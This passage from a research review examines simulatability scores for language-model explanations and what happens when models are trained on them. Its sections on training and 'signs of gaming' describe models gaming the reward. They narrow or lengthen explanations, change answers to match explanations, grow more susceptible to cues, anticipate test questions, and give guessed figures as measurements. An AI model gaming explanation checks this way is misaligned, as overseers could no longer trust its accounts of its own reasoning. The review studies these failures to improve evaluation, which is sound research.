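Human annotators agreed less about whether a news text had a key event or a surprising detail than about specific medical symptoms and suggestions, which also fits the idea that news units are vaguer. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.54 for news and 0.74 for medicine. Some of this difference could arise because kappa can be low just because nearly every label is "yes".

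But vagueness can't be the only reason. With the same prompts, Claude's chain-of-thought precision on news was 19 points higher than Llama's. Either Llama's summaries often left out something the units required, or Claude wrote vaguer explanations or longer summaries. Output length needs checking because a summary that includes everything will satisfy any explanation, much as an explanation that includes everything will pass a simple mention test.

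Some of the low medical scores probably come from errors in splitting up the explanations. GPT-4 Turbo missed a detail in eight of the 30 medical explanations, extracted one wrongly in four, and did both in one. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a suspected cause, as a symptom the patient had reported. A counterfactual patient would then have to mention asthma to count as simulatable.

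Limpijankit and colleagues argue that the evaluation did not cause the low medical scores. When they gave the target model its original explanation and asked it to answer the counterfactuals accordingly, precision rose to 1.00. This shows that the annotators could recognize the units when they were present, and that a perfect score was possible. It doesn't show that an uninformative explanation would score low, since a model told to include the key event would also score 1.00.

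A control that scores each output against an explanation of some other article or patient would help to settle the matter. For example, these swapped explanations might have a precision of 0.75 for news and 0.10 for medicine, while the real ones have 0.85 and 0.55. By the same calculation as NSG, the real explanations would then achieve 40% of the possible improvement for news and 50% for medicine, reversing the order of the two tasks. These figures are invented, but the study has no baseline that would rule them out.

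Karvonen and colleagues do include a baseline when they test explanations for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. They turn the target model's possible behaviour into true-or-false claims and ask a simulator to predict which are true from the transcript, with and without the model's explanation. Across five simulators, the explanations did not improve predictions for the small Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The behaviours were chosen because they were strange, so ordinary summaries might be easier to explain. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a high proportion of matching units means an explanation helped.

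### Picking the real output from decoys

Chen and colleagues proposed another way to handle free text, called contrastive simulation, but left it for future work. The simulator sees the target model's real output mixed with fake ones and uses the explanation to pick the real one. For example, if the task is summarization and the explanation is that named entities are important, the fake summaries should contain none. A simulator that follows the explanation will then pick the real summary if the model did include named entities.

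*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) is a precedent that tested predictions of single words. People saw the beginning of a text, two possible next words and an explanation, and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had predicted. Some explanations covered only why the model predicted a word, while others covered why it predicted that word rather than the alternative. The study also tested people without an explanation.

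This method turns free text into a choice between a few options, so accuracy, NSG and proper scoring rules work again. With one real output and three decoys, random guessing is right 25% of the time. The simulator compares whole texts, so long outputs and partial matches no longer need special rules.

The result depends heavily on the decoys, though. The obvious decoys for testing "include the key event" are summaries that leave it out. Most people would reject these as bad summaries without reading the explanation, so accuracy could be high even if the explanation contributed nothing. But if the decoys follow the explanation as closely as the real output does, even an accurate explanation can't help anyone choose between them.

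Writing decoys to suit each explanation would also repeat a weakness of counterfactuals written that way, since a vague explanation would get an easier test than a detailed one. Researchers could instead test every explanation with the same decoys, taken from other models' summaries of the same article. Nearly all of those summaries would include the key event, so a simulator would need more specific knowledge of the target model to pick out its summary.

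## What happens when models are trained on such scores

Chen and colleagues suggested using simulatability scores to improve explanations as well as to measure them. Since GPT-4 could roughly approximate human simulators, they proposed reinforcement learning on scores from a language model. During this training, the target model writes several explanations, each receives a score, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score higher. In 2020, Hase and colleagues had already trained smaller models to write more simulatable explanations.

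### What each score would reward

We can predict some effects of training from the formulas, before any experiment. Suppose an explanation supports predictions about four questions, and these have a 99%, 95%, 90% and 70% chance of being right. Its expected precision is the average, 88.5%. This would rise to 94.7% if the explanation didn't cover the last question, and to 99% if it covered only the first. Leaving out a below-average question always raises the average, so training on precision alone should favour narrow explanations.

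Training on generality alone should favour scattered claims. Generality doesn't depend on the target model's answers, so the claims needn't be true. An explanation that Casablanca has no pork and violins have nine strings would score very well, provided the generator wrote a question about each. Adding precision to the reward would remove the false claims but leave the explanations scattered, as in the two-case loan explanation.

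A different weakness of simulatability gain is that it depends on how one simulator reacts to the explanation. Suppose the target model gives the same answer to the original question and the counterfactual in 80% of pairs. A weak simulator predicts a change 30% of the time, roughly at random, so it is right 62% of the time. If an explanation's confident tone leads it to predict no change every time, its accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 18 points, even though the explanation may contain no information about the target model. A better simulator that already predicted no change every time would gain nothing.

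The reward still depends on the target model's real answers, so misleading the simulator doesn't raise it on average. But an explanation's wording only has to help that simulator predict answers to the training questions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives some reason to expect models to find wording that works only there. It used reinforcement learning to train models to shift another model's beliefs, and they found effective but misaligned shortcuts. The comparison is imperfect because that reward depended on the shift in belief, whereas simulatability gain also requires a correct prediction.

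Two more predictions concern the target model's behaviour. First, a model can raise its gain by becoming harder to predict without the explanation, because gain is the difference between prediction accuracy with and without it. Second, a model can raise its precision by changing its answers to fit its explanation, because training usually changes the whole model. For example, a model that explains that all birds can fly can raise its precision by correcting the explanation, or by starting to answer that penguins can fly.

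### Finetuning on consistent answers

The first study to follow up the 2023 paper trained a model on examples instead of rewarding it with a score. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA-2 13B, an older open model. To create the training data, GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and wrote follow-up questions that the explanation could answer. Claude-2 then answered these questions and explained its answers, with instructions to stay consistent with the first explanation. The researchers used two different models because language models tend to favour their own outputs.

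In the illustration of the method, the second model writes that all birds can fly, so penguins can fly. Training on such data could therefore teach the model to change its answers to fit an explanation, even a false one.

The study used language models as simulators to measure precision, which it calls consistency. These are the averages in per cent.

| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
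| Four datasets used in training, related questions | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Seven unfamiliar datasets, related questions | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Seven unfamiliar datasets, paraphrased questions | 73.7 | 77.1 |

The paper describes the first two gains as relative improvements of 10.0% and 4.5%. It also claims an improvement on every dataset and both kinds of question, but its table shows a small drop, from 73.9 to 72.3, on paraphrased questions from the BoolQ dataset.

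The model's answers also became more accurate on average, which might have made them easier for a knowledgeable simulator to predict. That can't fully explain the gains, because precision rose by about three points or more on the three unfamiliar datasets where accuracy fell.

The main results don't include generality or the simulatable share, so they can't show whether the explanations became narrower. One example suggests they did. Before training, the model explained an answer about the television series *The Flash* by claiming that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, and none of the predictions from this explanation were right. Chen, Singh and colleagues describe the explanation it gave after training as more precise and less overgeneralized or vague. Dropping a false generalization is an improvement, but a model that also dropped its true generalizations would score just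 as well on precision. The researchers found no correlation between an explanation's length and its score on the unfamiliar datasets. This rules out changing the length as an easy way to raise the score, but it doesn't rule out narrower explanations, which can be any length.

In another example, training changed the model's answers. To explain which of two superhero films came out later, the model gave their release years, 2014 and 2015, both before and after training. The explanation's precision rose from 6% to 95% because the trained model answered related questions consistently with those years.

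Training on these scores can help readers, but it can also reduce accuracy. When LLaMA-2 wrote all the training data itself, precision on StrategyQA rose by 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%. In the main experiment, precision improved by 5.7% where the model's original answer was correct but only 1.2% where it was wrong, which is where a reader would most need to understand the model.

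### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, came much closer to training on simulatability itself. Their main target model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A simulator predicts the target's answer to a counterfactual without the chain of thought and then with it. Let $F_{\text{outcome}}$ and $F_{\text{reasoning}}$ be 1 if the respective prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chain of thought is helpful or harmful according to the difference:

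$$F_{\text{reasoning}} - F_{\text{outcome}} \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

This is the simulatability gain on a single question. Training makes chains of thought with $F_{\text{reasoning}} = 1$ more likely and the others less likely. It gives five times the usual weight to those that improve or worsen the simulator's prediction.

When the target model's reasoning fails the test, an untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator succeeds. The method combines reinforcement learning with imitation of these corrected examples. Hase and Potts also trained the target on some of its existing answers to the counterfactuals to keep its behaviour stable.

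The researchers used two kinds of counterfactual. In the first, the original question contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the counterfactual is the same question without it. The simulator has to infer whether the cue changed the answer. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example by inverting the original or asking about something else. The researchers selected related questions to which the target and the simulator gave different answers, so that the simulator couldn't rely on its own answer.

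Training produced large gains in the tests with cues. On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. For other datasets the paper reports the G-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. The G-mean rose by about 35 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B, how the test worked raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

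In one example, a woman who ate her husband's last donut asks whether this was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The training examples follow the same pattern, so the admission may be a learned formula. It is still informative as long as the model uses it only when the cue made a difference, and the low false-alarm rate on SNLI suggests that this was mostly the case.

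Results on related questions were much weaker, with a headline improvement of about 2 points. The advantage of seeing the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. Predictions didn't improve on MMLU. On a second set of ethics questions and on legal questions, they improved because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. In these two of the eight main comparisons, the model raised its score by changing its answers, as the formulas predict.

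### Signs of gaming

The paper also gives evidence for the prediction that gain rewards surprising behaviour. A chain of thought can be helpful, in the sense defined above, only if the simulator is wrong without it. When the prompt contains a cue, the simulator is wrong without the chain of thought mostly when the cue has changed the model's answer. Giving those cases extra weight therefore rewards the model for being influenced by cues as well as for disclosing that influence. Hase and Potts report that a weight above five can make cues more influential, and they chose five because it kept the influence roughly constant in the larger models.

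Reinforcement learning without rewriting lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than rewriting on kinds of cue absent from training, with a G-mean of about 67% compared with 81%. The extra words may have helped the simulator without describing the model any better, though the longer reasoning could also have included more of the real causes.

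When the researchers put the cue in the counterfactual instead of the original question, the model learned to say in advance how it would respond to a cue, but it had to guess which cue would appear. If it discussed a hidden answer key and the counterfactual cited a professor, its reasoning didn't help predict its answer. The model had adapted to the set of cues that the researchers used. If they had used only one cue, the model would have seemed to have learned a more general skill.

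In a subtler case, a father says he isn't taking his son camping because the boy knows how to swim. In the counterfactual, the boy can't swim. After training, the model's reasoning on the original includes the remark that being unable to swim wouldn't prevent anybody from attending. This is irrelevant to a boy who can swim, but it practically answers the counterfactual. Hase and Potts treat it as more general reasoning, and it may be. But the model that rewrote the training examples was given each counterfactual and the target's answer to it, and its instructions allowed it to add facts relevant to the counterfactual. Training on such examples could teach a model to anticipate test questions as well as to explain its original answer.

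The gains with cues also appeared on unfamiliar material. After training on MMLU alone, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved its G-mean from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions and from 55% to 90% on science questions. However, with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, Qwen3-235B learned the training examples perfectly but improved only from 53% to 57% on new ones. Skill with cues also didn't transfer to related questions.

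### Rewarding explanations of general rules

A single explanation can also describe how a model handles a whole class of requests. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to make such descriptions match their behaviour. The method can raise precision by updating only the explanations or only the behaviour.

In their first test, a model learns to generate sequences of heads and tails for named coins with different biases, then states each coin's probability of heads. The reward is the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated probability. This is a proper scoring rule that a program can calculate, so the model can't raise its score by being persuasive. On coins left out of the training with this reward, the $R^2$ between stated and actual frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

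In the second test, the model writes a short rule in ordinary language about how it handles, for example, requests for hate speech. Copies of the model then judge whether its real responses comply with the rule. Rewarding compliance has a weakness, because almost any response complies with a permissive enough rule. Each judge follows a different ethical theory, which should lower the score of a rule that readers can interpret to suit their own values.

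A separate model, the auditor, then used the rules to predict refusals. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%. The original rules seem to have misled it, since a coin flip would have been right half the time. Whether 92% is good depends on how often the model refused. If it complied with 92% of requests, the rule "I comply with everything" would have done equally well. Still, the auditor hadn't supplied the reward, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judges used in training.

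### Imitating investigation reports

Karvonen and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result, but they did not train explanations on a simulatability score. In their method, an agent looks for odd behaviour in a target model, edits the prompt in several ways, and measures how each edit changes the behaviour. The agent then writes a report that lists the supported causes, the rejected ones and the experiments behind each. The researchers finetuned the target model to produce this report when asked why it had behaved that way. Qwen3-8B was trained on 21,780 reports, most of them produced by the much stronger Claude Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was trained on 33,922 reports that it had produced by investigating itself.

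The test used investigations left out of the training. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The untrained models' explanations hadn't helped the simulators. For both target models, the explanations written after training helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so trusting a bad explanation could reduce their accuracy more. The reports list a measured effect for each edit, which may have encouraged false confidence. A model asked about a new case has run no experiments, so any figures it gives are guesses presented as measurements. But this is unlikely to be the only cause, because training on a short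 summary instead of the full report made no consistent difference.

In a test with planted cues, the explanations from the smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, barely distinguished between cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer and cases where it had not. They attributed the answer to the opinion 84% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. The larger model distinguished them better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

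The same investigations were more useful for a simpler task. When the researchers trained the models to answer only yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour, both came close to Opus 4.8 on new cases. So the data contained usable information about the models, even though imitating the reports didn't reliably produce useful explanations. These predictions don't necessarily depend on special self-knowledge, since a different model trained on the same data predicted the target's behaviour equally well.

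These results contrast with the positive NSG scores that Mayne and colleagues reported for untrained explanations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast may be due to the difference between structured records and open-ended prompts. This is plausible, because only a few features of a record could matter, whereas a long conversation may contain hundreds that could. They also caution that their test may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be right about the cause without addressing the particular edit in the claim.

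The split between weak and strong simulators fits the prediction about training on gain with one weak simulator, but doesn't confirm it, because the training never rewarded the models for persuading anyone. The split does show that persuasive explanations can improve weak simulators' predictions and worsen strong simulators' predictions, so a reward from a weak simulator could favour explanations that mislead a stronger simulator.

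### Which safeguards have support

The evidence most strongly supports testing explanations with simulators that weren't used in training, including some stronger than the one that supplied the reward. If Karvonen's team had used only the weakest simulator, the trained explanations would have looked like a success. Hase and Potts name one simulator for each of their main experiments. It apparently both supplied the reward and measured the result, so their gains would be more convincing if a second simulator confirmed them. The same applies to *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards explanations using a fixed simulator of human decisions. Its logarithmic reward penalizes explanations that lead to confident mistakes, but only mistakes that the simulator predicts people will make.

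Training also gives researchers more reason to fix the test counterfactuals in advance, and they now have to hide these from anyone who writes training examples as well as from the model. Karvonen's team based every claim on a measured outcome, so a persuasive explanation couldn't change whether the claim counted as true. A claim was true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by no more than 15. The failure with cues that argue against an answer shows that the hidden set should include new kinds of counterfactual, since fresh examples of a familiar kind wouldn't have revealed it.

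None of these studies tracked how coverage changed during training, so the case for reporting coverage along with accuracy rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. In the 2024 finetuning study, precision on unfamiliar datasets rose from 76.1% to 79.4%. If simulators had been able to make a prediction on 60% of the questions before training and 57.5% after, they would have predicted about 46% of all questions correctly both times, and the whole gain in precision would have come from making predictions on fewer questions.

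Changes in the target model's answers need a separate check. Hase and Potts reported how well the simulator predicted without the reasoning, which showed that some gains came from the answers. Karvonen's team tried to prevent such changes when training Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour, by adding a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. The penalty didn't improve the predictions, but it kept the model's normal behaviour almost the same, so the model was still predicting the behaviour the researchers had measured.
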